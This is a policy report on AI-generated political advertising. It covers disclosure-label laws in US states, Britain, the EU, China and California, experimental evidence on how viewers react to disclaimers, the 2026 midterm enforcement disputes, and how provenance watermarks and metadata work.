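An AI label shown on screen names nobody, but the data attached to the file may identify people. Utah's 2024 law requires synthetic campaign material to carry a tamper-evident record of its author, anyone who later altered it and the use of AI. For an anonymous author, this record is a source disclosure, so the *McIntyre* objection applies in full.

Colorado requires less. The metadata must identify the AI tool and the date and time of creation, which don't tell a reader who made the content. But the company behind the tool might be able to identify the creator if it logs what its customers make, and a court could order it to hand over the log.

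Enforcement can expose an author even if the file contains no identifying data, because the state must find out who runs an anonymous account to fine it for a missing AI label. American courts often require a plaintiff to show a plausible case before ordering a platform to identify a user. But a law that allows any viewer to sue lets many more people seek such an order, including an employer or a politician who mainly wants the name.

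This conflicts with the needs of enforcement. A detailed creation record might have settled whether the makers of the Brink ad used AI, but the same record would help a school board identify an anonymous critic like Margaret McIntyre.

Legislators could reduce the conflict by requiring a mark that identifies only the tool, and by keeping records about people only for paid ads from registered committees, which have already given their names. Keeping the author's name in a confidential file is a weaker safeguard. California posted nearly 2,000 charity donor lists online after promising to keep them confidential.

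### Britain and Europe

British and EU rules themselves protect some anonymous speech. Britain exempts private individuals' unpaid posts, and the EU exempts personal opinions. McIntyre would have needed an imprint on a printed leaflet about a British election, but not on an unpaid Facebook post making the same argument.

European courts apply a different test from US courts. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society, which judges interpret as requiring restrictions to be proportionate. In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights considered a British law that barred unauthorized people from spending more than £5 on promoting a candidate. Phyllis Bowman, an anti-abortion campaigner, had distributed leaflets on the candidates' views. The court accepted that Britain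 could limit such spending but found the £5 limit disproportionate.

The European Court of Human Rights has treated online anonymity similarly. *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021) concerned Austrian court orders requiring a newspaper to identify readers who had posted hostile comments about politicians. The European court held that online anonymity is not an absolute right, but that the Austrian courts should have weighed it against the politicians' interests before ordering disclosure.

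The EU's AI Act strikes a similar balance for satire. An obviously satirical deepfake still needs a notice, but the notice must not spoil the audience's enjoyment of the work. California's label would probably have failed that requirement, but a discreet caption could meet it.

The European method makes it easier to keep a disclosure rule while correcting its excesses, but it leaves speakers less certain of their legal position. The American cases protect individual speakers more strongly, but courts strike down whole laws because of their worst provisions. Both approaches are slow, as Bowman won six years after the election in which she handed out her leaflets, and McIntyre died before the Supreme Court ruled for her, seven years after the meeting in Westerville.

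## Experiments on what a disclaimer does to viewers and advertisers

When a labelling law survives in court, campaigns still decide whether to obey it. Some leave labels off because they don't know the rule. Others may leave them off because they expect a label to hurt them, and experiments suggest they are partly right. Most viewers miss a typical notice, so it does the advertiser little harm. But an AI label that viewers notice tends to lower their opinion of the ad or the candidate behind it, sometimes even when the ad contains no AI.

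### Most viewers miss the notice

In *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels* (2021), Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues tested 17 labels on a Dutch trade union's video ad about the minimum wage. The experiment had 2,424 participants, including a control group that saw no label. The text labels appeared in large white letters on a black background for ten seconds, more than twice the four seconds that Michigan and the FEC require. Even so, most people missed most of the labels.

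Participants who missed a label felt much the same about the ad and the union as the control group. Those who noticed one better understood what the advertiser wanted. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice a label, and attentive people may understand ads better even without a label.

Participants were more likely to notice long disclaimers that took up two frames. They also noticed a traffic light that rated the ad's claims, and they found the ad less credible when the light was red or orange. A traffic light cannot show a sponsor's name and address, but a simple symbol might suit AI disclosure, which conveys a single fact.

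Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible transparency*, tracked the eyes of 177 students as they scrolled through a mock Facebook feed with one party ad and six other posts. The ad carried either Facebook's old "sponsored" notice, its newer notice naming the party that paid, or the newer wording on a blue frame that the researchers designed.

| Notice | Looked at the notice | Recalled one sponsored post | Recalled it, among those who looked |
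|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 35.9% | 9.7% | 5% |
| "Sponsored", with the payer's name | 41.0% | 17.9% | 19% |
| Payer's name on a blue frame | 42.9% | 48.6% | 73% |

The small differences in how many people looked at the notice could be due to chance, but the differences in recall were too large for that. The blue frame seems to have helped people understand what they were looking at, without getting many more of them to look at the notice. It also did not make the ad significantly more annoying.

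The groups were small, with only 74 students seeing either of the two newer notices. Students had to recall how many sponsored posts the feed contained, so some probably guessed correctly. A University of Georgia eye-tracking study of 120 people, also called *Invisible transparency*, found that users do look at Facebook's newer notice.

People can notice a source disclosure without turning against the ad. *Shielding citizens?* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,331 people that tested notices modelled on several laws and proposals. Two of the notices made participants more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, with only a slim chance of making the ad less effective.

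Real notices are often harder to read than those in experiments. Coders in the British audit judged more than a third of the imprints illegible.

### The advantage of an unfamiliar name

A source disclosure can hurt an ad if it names a party the viewer opposes. In *Online political adverts*, Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024) showed British voters real Facebook ads about climate change, sex education and shipbuilding. They changed the logo, name and "Paid for by" line so that each ad seemed to come from Labour, the Conservatives or an unfamiliar group such as "Atmospheric Rescue". Participants rated each ad on seven-point scales.

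The first experiment recruited 402 people and analysed the 201 who supported Labour or the Conservatives. They trusted an ad about one point more when it carried their own party's branding than when it carried the opposing party's. Their trust in ads with the unfamiliar group's branding fell in between. A second experiment with 404 people, for which the researchers registered their predictions in advance, found the same pattern with smaller effects.

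The shipbuilding ad was a real example of a partisan ad that looked non-partisan. The group behind it, Keep Britain Afloat, had links to the Unite trade union and through it to Labour. In the first experiment, Conservative supporters trusted the ad about as much when it carried the group's name as when it carried their own party's name, and more than when it carried Labour's.

A third experiment, with 1,108 people, kept the unfamiliar group's branding on every ad and changed only the imprint in the small print. Naming the participant's own party rather than the opposing one made no significant difference. Trust was higher when the imprint named only the unfamiliar group than when it named the opposing party, but only by about a sixth of a standard deviation.

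A party that campaigns through a front group therefore seems to gain more from leaving its logo off the ad than from leaving its name out of the small print. The British government's plan to put party names in imprints may change few minds unless the names are prominent. Some American research is more encouraging. *Examining the effect of disclaimer options on the effectiveness of group advertising* notes that several studies found disclosure can reduce the advantages of anonymity.

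### AI labels lower trust in the advertiser

An AI label does not identify anyone, but viewers may still think less of the candidate who used AI. In 2024, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed about 1,000 people ads for invented candidates in invented county commission races. The ads had either no label, a label that Michigan requires, or one that Florida requires.

The Michigan label in the test warned that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and that it showed speech or conduct that did not occur. Michigan requires this wording only for deceptive material. The notice at issue in the Brink complaint is closer to the Florida label, which stated that the video's makers had used generative AI for all or part of it.

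Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the labels lowered participants' ratings of candidates from their own party and of candidates with no clear party. They did not necessarily lower ratings of the other party's candidates, probably because those were already low. Brennen pointed out that campaigns use ads to raise money and get their own supporters to vote, so even a small loss of trust among those supporters could matter.

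Participants rated the attacker and the target about equally when an attack ad had no label. A label significantly lowered the attacker's rating but did not change the target's.

The effects were small overall, partly because many people did not notice the labels. As many as 37 percent of participants did not recall any wording about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Participants who saw the Michigan label, like those who saw no label, generally guessed that the makers had used technology such as video editing. Viewers may therefore have learned from the Michigan label that something was fake, but not that AI was involved.

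An AI disclaimer may hurt an outside group less than it hurts a candidate. If Michigan Values PAC had put one on the Brink ad, viewers who disapproved could not have voted against the PAC. They might have trusted the ad's message less, but the experiment does not show whether they would have held it against Brink's rivals.

The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation tested whether the label itself causes distrust. It made two versions of a mock mayoral ad with the same script, one with no AI-generated content and one that used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different people saw each version with and without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions as they watched.

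Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval of an ad's message fell sharply when the ad carried an AI disclaimer. Viewers became more sceptical even if the ad contained no AI content. Disclaimers in larger type reduced trust, while many viewers missed those in smaller type. People more familiar with technology were less likely to react badly.

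The consultants have an interest in this result because their members have to put the notices on ads. The article gives neither the sample size nor the size of the fall in approval, so the effect cannot be compared with the small ones in the New York University test. Still, the consultants' study put the same notice on an ad made without AI, which separated distrust of the label from distrust of odd-looking footage. The result suggests that a campaign could suffer for labelling an ad that is mostly genuine, as Michigan's "in whole or substantially" wording can require.

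Another industry study, by MediaScience, found no such penalty. It tested four ways of labelling video ads as AI-generated and found no decline in any measure of performance, according to TV Technology's *Study*. The labels did make viewers more aware that the ads were AI-generated. But the study covered video advertising in general, and a label may do more harm when viewers are deciding whether to trust a candidate.

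Research outside campaign advertising suggests that labels affect trust more than persuasion:

- *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not participants already suspected it.
- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment on a representative sample of British adults. Labelling a text as AI-generated made people think it less accurate but had limited broader effects.
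- *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written policy arguments on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and telling people that AI had written them made no significant difference.

The last result may not apply to deepfakes. Readers can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, but a fake recording works by making people believe that something happened. A label that viewers notice ought to weaken that belief, but it may not remove the ad's emotional effect. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that people might still feel negatively about a public figure after seeing a video they knew was synthetic.

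### What labels do to unlabelled fakes

If people expect AI ads to carry labels, they may take a missing label as a sign that the footage is real. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on a similar problem, the implied truth effect. When only some items carried a credibility warning, people found the others more credible, even after researchers explained the labelling policy to them.

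Those warnings marked disputed content, so the research is only indirect evidence about AI labels. An unlabelled deepfake could plausibly benefit in the same way, perhaps more, because viewers often cannot check whether a video is real. General warnings about fakes may have a different effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites two studies in which warnings made people more sceptical of videos whether or not they were deepfakes.

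Labels may also hurt honest campaigns more when other campaigns don't comply. In another experiment cited in the EEG paper, people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. They trusted profiles attributed to AI less, but only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human writing. Voters in an election also see a mixture of genuine and AI-made ads. A law that only some campaigns obey could therefore lower trust in the campaigns that label their ads and raise trust in those that don't.

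### When a campaign would label

Suppose a campaign cares only about its own advantage. It will add a required label when

*p* × *F* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of being caught and penalized for leaving the label off, *F* is the penalty, and *C* is what the label costs the campaign. *C* includes the support lost among viewers who notice the label and any extra credibility that the ad would have gained without one.

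None of these experiments measured *C* in money, so these numbers are illustrative. Say a campaign spends $100,000 on an AI-made ad, and a clear label would make the ad 5 percent less effective. The label then costs the campaign about $5,000, which is *C*. If monitors find a third of unlabelled AI ads and officials penalize half of those, *p* is 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six. The campaign will label the ad only if the penalty is above $5,000 ÷ 1/6, or $30,000.

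Michigan's maximum penalty for a first violation is $250, which makes the expected penalty about $42. Even if the state caught every violation, leaving the label off would still cost less than including it.

The penalty needed depends on the cost of the label and the chance of being penalized:

| Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed if the label costs $5,000 | Penalty needed if it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
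| 1 in 100 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 6 | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Certain | $5,000 | $1,000 |

If the penalty for omitting a label were about $38,500, the FEC's average settlement, a label that cost an advertiser $5,000 would be worth including only if the chance of paying the penalty was above 13 percent.

A campaign can also reduce the harm a label does to it by making the label hard to see. A small, faint label like the one on the Republicans' Talarico deepfake may hardly hurt the campaign and still satisfy the law, so campaigns would often choose one. Legislators can require a larger label, but that would hurt the campaign more, so they would also need higher penalties or better detection to get campaigns to comply.

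Campaigns can avoid the label by not using AI, but state laws seem to have led few to do so. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that candidates in states with AI disclosure or prohibition laws did not produce measurably less AI content than candidates elsewhere.

The condition leaves out several reasons why campaigns obey unenforced rules. Their lawyers may insist on a notice, they may fear the embarrassment of being caught without one, or they may be used to adding it. In the British audit, most of the items that needed an imprint had one, although nobody paid a penalty for the missing ones.

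Professional norms may help with AI labels too. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, only 20 percent of Republican consultants, 11 percent of Democratic ones and 6 percent of nonpartisan ones thought it would be ethical to run an ad made entirely with AI without telling the public, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). The consultants were answering their own trade association, and some may behave differently in a close race.

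Facebook's post-election ban on political ads suggested that advertisers are also less likely to disclose out of habit when disclosure hurts them. An AI label probably hurts a campaign more than a "paid for by" line does, but much less than a ban. Established campaigns with lawyers and reputations may therefore accept the label, but a group that plans to dissolve after the election has little reason to use one unless the penalty is large and likely.

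## State AI disclaimer laws in the 2026 US midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national elections in which more than half of the states had AI election laws in force. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI, of which only 27 percent carried an AI disclosure.

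The other 73 percent did not necessarily break the law, because many of them needed no notice. It is still unknown how often campaigns obeyed the new laws. There is clearer evidence that campaigns accused of violations by their opponents faced few consequences, since none of the prominent disputes is known to have produced a fine or a court order by early December.

### What the laws required

Twenty-nine states had election deepfake laws in effect during the campaign, and courts had permanently blocked the laws of two more, California and Hawaii, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*. Both the count and the list come from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Of the 31 states, 28 had passed laws requiring disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas had banned certain deepfakes even if labeled (Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements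 go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026)). Excluding California and Hawaii, 26 states had disclosure laws in effect and three had bans.

The count is approximate. A federal judge ruled against Montana's law in September, so the number in force on election day may have been 28. California's separate rule for political committees, which nobody had challenged, was still in force. Hawaii has replaced its blocked law with one that covers ads in general and prohibits deepfakes without the subject's consent.

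States that require AI disclaimers let a campaign air an ad showing an opponent confessing to a crime that never happened, as long as the ad has the required label. These states differ on which label they require and when. Michigan has two rules, one in its campaign finance law and one aimed at deepfakes. New York and Wisconsin passed their laws in 2024, and Texas passed its ban in 2019.

| Law | When it applies | What it covers | Label | Penalty or remedy |
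|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, campaign finance rule | All year | Paid ads with wholly or substantially AI-generated content | States that AI generated the ad "in whole or substantially" | Fine of up to $250 for a first violation |
| Michigan, deepfake rule | 90 days before an election | Realistic fakes meant to hurt a candidate and deceive voters | States that the media "has been manipulated by technical means" | Criminal penalties; the person depicted, among others, can ask a court to stop the ad |
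| New York | All year | Realistic fakes in political communications, however made | "This video has been manipulated" | The candidate depicted can ask a court to stop the ad and recover legal costs |
| Wisconsin | All year | Campaign audio and video made with generative AI | "This content generated by AI" | Fine of up to $1,000 per violation |
| Texas | 30 days before an election | Videos made to deceive that show a real person doing something they did not do | None, and a label is no defence | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine |

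State laws can treat even a simple ad differently. Suppose a campaign for state office runs a television ad in mid-September with a lifelike fake of its opponent giving a speech. The ad would be covered by both Michigan rules if it ran there, and by state law in New York or Wisconsin. In Texas, it would be legal until early October, and after that it would be a crime if prosecutors could prove that the campaign intended to deceive.

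If an ad's only AI-generated content is a handshake used in place of stock footage, Wisconsin requires a notice because its law depends on how the campaign made the video, not on whether the video could mislead anyone. New York probably doesn't, since a generic handshake does not misrepresent anything that happened. In Michigan, the requirement depends on whether one clip makes the ad "substantially" AI-generated.

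Wisconsin's wording handles ads that mix real and AI footage better than Michigan's. The notice has to appear during the part of the video that contains AI content, so a campaign can label one fake scene without suggesting that its genuine footage is fake too. New York's label could instead make fake content seem less altered than it is, because it does not mention AI and viewers could take "manipulated" to mean ordinary editing. Viewers in the New York University experiment interpreted similar wording from Michigan that way.

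In 2025, Texas lawmakers considered a bill that would have required notices on political ads that use AI or substantially alter real images (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The bill did not become law, so Texas required no AI notice on the deepfakes that appeared there, including some of the year's best known.

### A count that grew from 33 ads to 220

The Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 AI ads when it published its first count in May, and 20 of them had first run since the beginning of April (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). Its September update listed 164 (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). The October figures appear in Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

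| Published | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share with an AI notice | Approximate number with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 16 |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | 51 |
| 15 October (ads to 11 October) | 220 | Over $137 million | 27% | 60 |

For the whole 2024 campaign, the same researchers had identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads.

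After the election, Deck (2026), in a short item crediting Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, reported that political campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That comparison suggests that the total continues Wesleyan's series. Deck did not report how many of the ads had a notice, so the October share seems to be the latest available.

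*Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports that political ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October. Even at $187 million, identified AI ads accounted for less than 3 percent of that total.

Republican candidates and groups paid for most of the ads. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that their share rose from 70 percent in May, when the category also included conservative groups, to 81 percent in October, when they accounted for 88 percent of the spending. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told her that Republican leaders' support for AI had made the party's voters more receptive to such ads. Because of this imbalance, Democrats brought most of the complaints, which makes it easier for the accused to dismiss them as campaign tactics.

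In September, ads without a notice made up 69 percent of the ads but 78 percent of the spending, an average of about $550,000 for each unlabelled ad and $345,000 for each labelled one. Wisconsin's maximum fine of $1,000 is about 0.2 percent of the average spent on an unlabelled ad, and Michigan's $250 is about 0.05 percent.

The share of labelled ads fell from 48 to 27 percent, but this does not necessarily mean that campaigns grew less willing to disclose. The drop is steeper among newly found ads. Of the 131 ads that Wesleyan added between May and September, about 35 (27%) had a notice. Of the 56 it added in the next five weeks, eight or nine did (about 15%).

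But the researchers also got better at finding ads without notices. In May they relied on news reports, searches for AI disclaimers, and spotting obvious deepfakes, such as an ad from the Maine governor's race in which a Republican candidate holds a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. Their staff had only just started checking ads for subtler signs of AI. By September they were looking for AI visuals of all kinds and confirming the ones their coders had flagged.

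A better search lowers the apparent labelling rate even if campaigns don't change their behaviour. Some campaigns may well have stopped labelling their ads as AI became routine, but these figures can't separate that from the effect of the better search.

### Why 27 percent is not a compliance rate

Wesleyan's list differs in several ways from the group of ads that needed a notice, and the errors push in opposite directions.

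Some unlabelled ads were legal. The 220 ads ran in 34 states, but at most 27 states had rules in force requiring a notice, counting California's rule for committees, so at least seven of the 34 had none. Even in states with a rule, an ad could fall outside the law because it ran too early, its AI content was not realistic enough, or AI had supplied only background images. Many of the most expensive races were for the US Senate, where it is unclear how far state notice rules apply. In Texas, which had no labelling rule, advertisers of all kinds spent $96 million on the Senate race in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

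Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) noted in June that some campaigns disclosed AI use voluntarily. Counting these voluntary disclosures as compliance would make state disclaimer laws look more effective than they were.

Searching for disclaimers also favours labelled ads, and the list leaves out AI that nobody noticed. It is hard to guess how much is missing, but AI use behind the scenes is now normal. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83 percent of political professionals used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Much of that was drafting scripts or analysing data, which no notice law covers. Some of it was cutting voiceovers, which a few of the laws might cover.

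The range of compliance rates that could lie behind the October count is very wide. Suppose that all 60 labelled ads needed their notices. The rate then depends on how many unlabelled ads also needed one, both among the 160 that Wesleyan found and among the ones it missed:

| Unlabelled ads found that needed a notice | Unlabelled ads missed that needed a notice | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 60 of 100 (60%) |
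| 80 | 0 | 60 of 140 (43%) |
| 80 | 80 | 60 of 220 (27%) |
| 160 | 160 | 60 of 380 (16%) |

If 30 of the labelled ads were voluntary, the rate in the top row would fall to 30 of 70, or 43 percent.

Because Wesleyan's list records individual ads, researchers could check the ones about state offices in New York and Wisconsin against each state's statute. Both states' rules apply all year, and state races avoid the complications of federal ones. This would exclude ads that needed no notice, though it would still miss AI that the coders failed to recognize. The sample might be only a dozen or so ads in each state, but it would be better evidence of whether these laws work than the national percentage.

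### Bruce Blakeman's walk in the park

The clearest apparent violation came from New York, in an ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes the 43-second video. AI-generated versions of New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Governor Kathy Hochul, Blakeman's opponent, introduce themselves and walk through a park, having a conversation that makes both look bad.

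Small text reading "paid for by Blakeman for New York" stays on screen throughout the 43-second ad, but the ad never mentions AI. The campaign complied with the older rule and apparently ignored the newer one, though it knew how to add a notice and had room for one.

This is what we would expect, since an AI notice hurts an ad more than a source disclosure does. Viewers could already guess the source from the attack on Hochul, but a notice that the video was fake would have undercut the ad. New York's law also requires the notice to be at least as large as the other text on screen, so the campaign could not have complied by putting it in smaller print than its own name.

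Blakeman's campaign did not immediately respond to the AP. One possible defence is that New York's rule covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from reality. The figures looked real enough for the video to pass at first as an ordinary campaign ad, but few viewers would believe that a governor agreed to appear in a film describing her as a "political delusion pill". A first ruling could settle whether the test applies to the pictures or to the story as a whole.

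The New York State Democratic Party complained to the state's Board of Elections in August, nine to thirteen weeks before the vote. The board does not seem to have issued a public decision before election day or in the month after it. The complaint also did not embarrass the campaign into adding a notice, at least in the ad the AP described in late September.

The law gave Hochul the quicker option of asking a court to stop the ad, but there is no sign that she did. Suing over an ad draws attention to it, and a judge might have been reluctant to stop a political message weeks before an election. The remedy could be more useful to a lesser-known candidate whose voters might believe a fake.

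### A letter to a congressman, and a duck

In August, Derrick Van Orden, a Republican member of Congress from Wisconsin, posted a video on X in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, said she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and give free healthcare to "every illegal alien". Cooke had never said this. On 30 September her lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter about what they called a pattern of such videos, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026). As far as is known, the dispute never reached a regulator.

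A cease-and-desist letter is a private demand with no legal force of its own. Van Orden publicly replied with an AI-generated video of a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yelling "cease and desist". Wisconsin's AI law posed little risk to him because it belongs to the state's campaign finance code, which regulates campaigns for state and local office, and he was running for Congress. Even if the law did apply to him, the maximum fine for one video would be $1,000.

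Wesleyan's totals cover advertising, so they miss posts like this one. A member of Congress can reach a large audience on X without buying anything. British law would at least have required an imprint on such a post from a candidate, but most American AI rules, like Michigan's campaign finance rule, depend on spending.

Candidates can send lawyers' letters even in states with no law on AI in campaign ads. In August Jessica Bichler, a Democratic candidate for the North Carolina state senate, sent one to her opponent, Michael Lee, over his AI-generated ads. North Carolina does not prohibit the use of AI in campaign ads, so her lawyers had to rely on any other claims she might have had. Candidates in such states can threaten to sue for defamation, but a defamation case takes far longer than a campaign.

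### When does the Texas window open?

Texas has the harshest penalty and the narrowest window of the laws compared above. In September, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint against the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick, whose campaign had run AI-generated ads that showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas".

The ban covers the 30 days before an election. For the 3 November election, it began on 4 October, after Patrick's ads had run. Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting, which would begin the ban about two weeks sooner. That makes sense given the ban's purpose, since many Texans vote early and a fake that appears in late September can reach them just before they do. But it is harder to defend as a reading of a criminal law, because courts usually resolve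 doubts about the scope of a crime in favour of the accused.

Patrick's campaign later removed the ads, and a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody". The complaint may have influenced the removal, but the campaign did not say so, and the ads had already run. The parody defence would also be strong in court, because the Texas offence requires intent to deceive, and a pun on a shirt suggests the campaign expected people to get the joke.

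The fake was based on a serious claim, that Goodwin favoured higher taxes, but a label would have added little because viewers who understood the pun already knew the shirt was not real. The realistic deepfakes in the same state's Senate race were more likely to mislead. One ad for the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented monologue about God and gender. In another, from the conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity, a fake Talarico wore a dress and sang a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children, as Tuquero reported in June.

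Citizens for Sanity's ad appeared more than four months before the election, so the 30-day ban did not apply. A short window protects political speech for most of the year, but it also allows a campaign to release a fake in the summer, let people share it, and stop paying for it before the window opens. Michigan's 90-day deepfake rule has the same gap, though the state's campaign finance rule covers paid ads all year.

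### Labels that count but cannot be read

The National Republican Senatorial Committee's March deepfake of Talarico had a small, faint label. Texas required no notice, so the committee had no minimum size to meet.

The same label stayed on screen long enough to meet Michigan's rule, but Michigan and New York also regulate size. A faint notice in a corner would probably fail both states' size rules if the ad had much other text and the rules applied to a federal race.

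Wesleyan counts an ad like this one as having a disclaimer. The researchers recorded whether an ad disclosed AI use but published no measure of whether viewers could read the notice. In the British audit, most items that needed an imprint had one, but few met the guidance in full. If AI notices are even roughly as hard to read as those imprints, viewers learned about the AI use from the notice in well under 27 percent of AI ads.

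Rules on the size of a notice would be easier to enforce than rules on whether one is needed. An official can measure the letters in a recording of the ad without finding out how it was made. But size rules only help once a campaign has admitted to using AI.

### Complaints outlast campaigns

The timing of the main disputes was unfavourable to anyone hoping for a ruling before the vote:

| Ad | Challenge | Time before the vote | Known result |
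|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Values PAC's ad about Bridget Brink | Complaint to the state, June | Up to about two months before the August primary | In July the state was still reviewing whether its rule applied |
| Bruce Blakeman's ads, New York | Complaint to the Board of Elections, August | 9 to 13 weeks | None public |
| Michael Lee's ads, North Carolina | Lawyers' letter, August | 9 to 13 weeks | None public |
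| Dan Patrick's ads, Texas | Criminal complaint, September | 5 to 9 weeks | Campaign removed the ads |
| Derrick Van Orden's videos, Wisconsin | Lawyers' letter, 30 September | Just under 5 weeks | Van Orden replied with a video mocking it |

Two months may not be long enough to decide a case about a missing AI label, because the dispute is usually about something other than whether the label is missing. Officials have to decide whether the law covers the race, the date and the type of content, and in the Brink case they also had to find out whether the ad contained AI. None of these officials had an earlier ruling to follow. They also have to hear from the campaign, which has good reason to answer slowly.

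Experience with older disclosure rules suggests that complaints about missing AI notices will take a long time to resolve. At the FEC's average pace in past years, a complaint filed in mid-August 2026 would be resolved between June 2027 and October 2028. State boards have smaller caseloads and might be quicker, but their officials will have to divide their attention between these complaints and ordinary campaign finance violations, which they already know how to handle.

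Late rulings are still useful. Campaign lawyers in New York could rely on a published decision that Blakeman's ad needed a notice when they interpret the law in 2028, and legislators could use a decision that it did not to see what to rewrite. In Montana, a dispute over altered mailers in the spring primaries ended before the general election, when a federal judge ruled against the state's law. That case took only about four months because the challengers just had to show that the law was unconstitutional, while an official enforcing such a law has to prove what a particular campaign did.

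## General AI labelling laws in the European Union, China and California

In the midterm disputes, campaigns decided whether to label their own AI ads, and officials had no outside record to check them against. General laws passed in the European Union, China and California could create one. They require companies that make AI tools to put a machine-readable mark in the images, sound and video the tools produce, no matter who uses them.

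All three laws were at least partly in force by early December 2026. Neither the EU nor California is known to have penalized anyone yet. China has been enforcing its rules for more than a year, but unlabelled AI videos were still easy to find on its major platforms in June 2026.

### From the tool to the viewer

Suppose a campaign asks an AI video generator for a clip of its opponent taking a bribe. The generator can add three kinds of signal:

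- A visible label is text or a logo on the picture itself, like the words "AI GENERATED" in the corner of the Republicans' Talarico deepfake.
- Signed metadata is a record attached to the file that names the tool and the time of creation. The toolmaker signs it cryptographically, so software can tell whether anyone has changed it. The leading standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).
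- An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or the sound that people do not notice but matching software can detect. Google calls its version SynthID.

When the campaign posts the clip, the platform's software can check it for the metadata or watermark and display a notice if it finds either. If the platform doesn't do this, the hidden marks only help people who run the file through a checking tool.

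The signal that identifies content as AI-generated can be lost, and some tools never add one. A screenshot creates a new file without the old file's metadata, and saving a video in another format can also remove the metadata. TechInformed explains that the C2PA standard makes tampering evident but cannot stop anyone from removing the record of a file's origin. Some systems therefore keep a copy of the record elsewhere and use a watermark to find it again. But *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study by the Oxford China Policy Lab, notes that strong compression, or regenerating the picture with another AI model, can destroy watermarks.

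People can also mark genuine content as AI-generated. *SB 1000* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes running a real video through an AI tool that adds only a watermark. A politician's supporters could do this to an embarrassing recording and cite the watermark as proof that it was fake.

The three laws divide responsibility for these steps differently:

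| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers must add a hidden mark to | Images, sound, video and text | Images, sound, video and text | Images, sound and video |
| Visible label | Publishers must label deepfakes and some text | Toolmakers must label content that could confuse the public, and users must declare AI content | Not required |
| Platforms must look for marks and tell viewers | No | Yes | From 1 January 2027, for the largest platforms |
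| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Set by other laws | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 covers both the company that makes an AI tool and whoever publishes its output. Since 2 August 2026, people and organizations that use AI professionally to make a deepfake have had to disclose that it is artificial. They must do the same for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This fills a gap in the EU's political advertising rules, which do not require a notice when AI made the ad.

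The EU delayed toolmakers' duty to mark AI output until 2 December, but only for systems already on the market. Systems new to the market from 2 August had to comply immediately, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Any company that misses the deadline risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

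The European Commission's final guidelines, which the law firm Reed Smith (2026) summarizes, exempt toolmakers from marking translations, computer code, short outputs and material that only machines will read. The guidelines also exempt systems for internal business use if the output stays inside the organization and there are safeguards against misuse.

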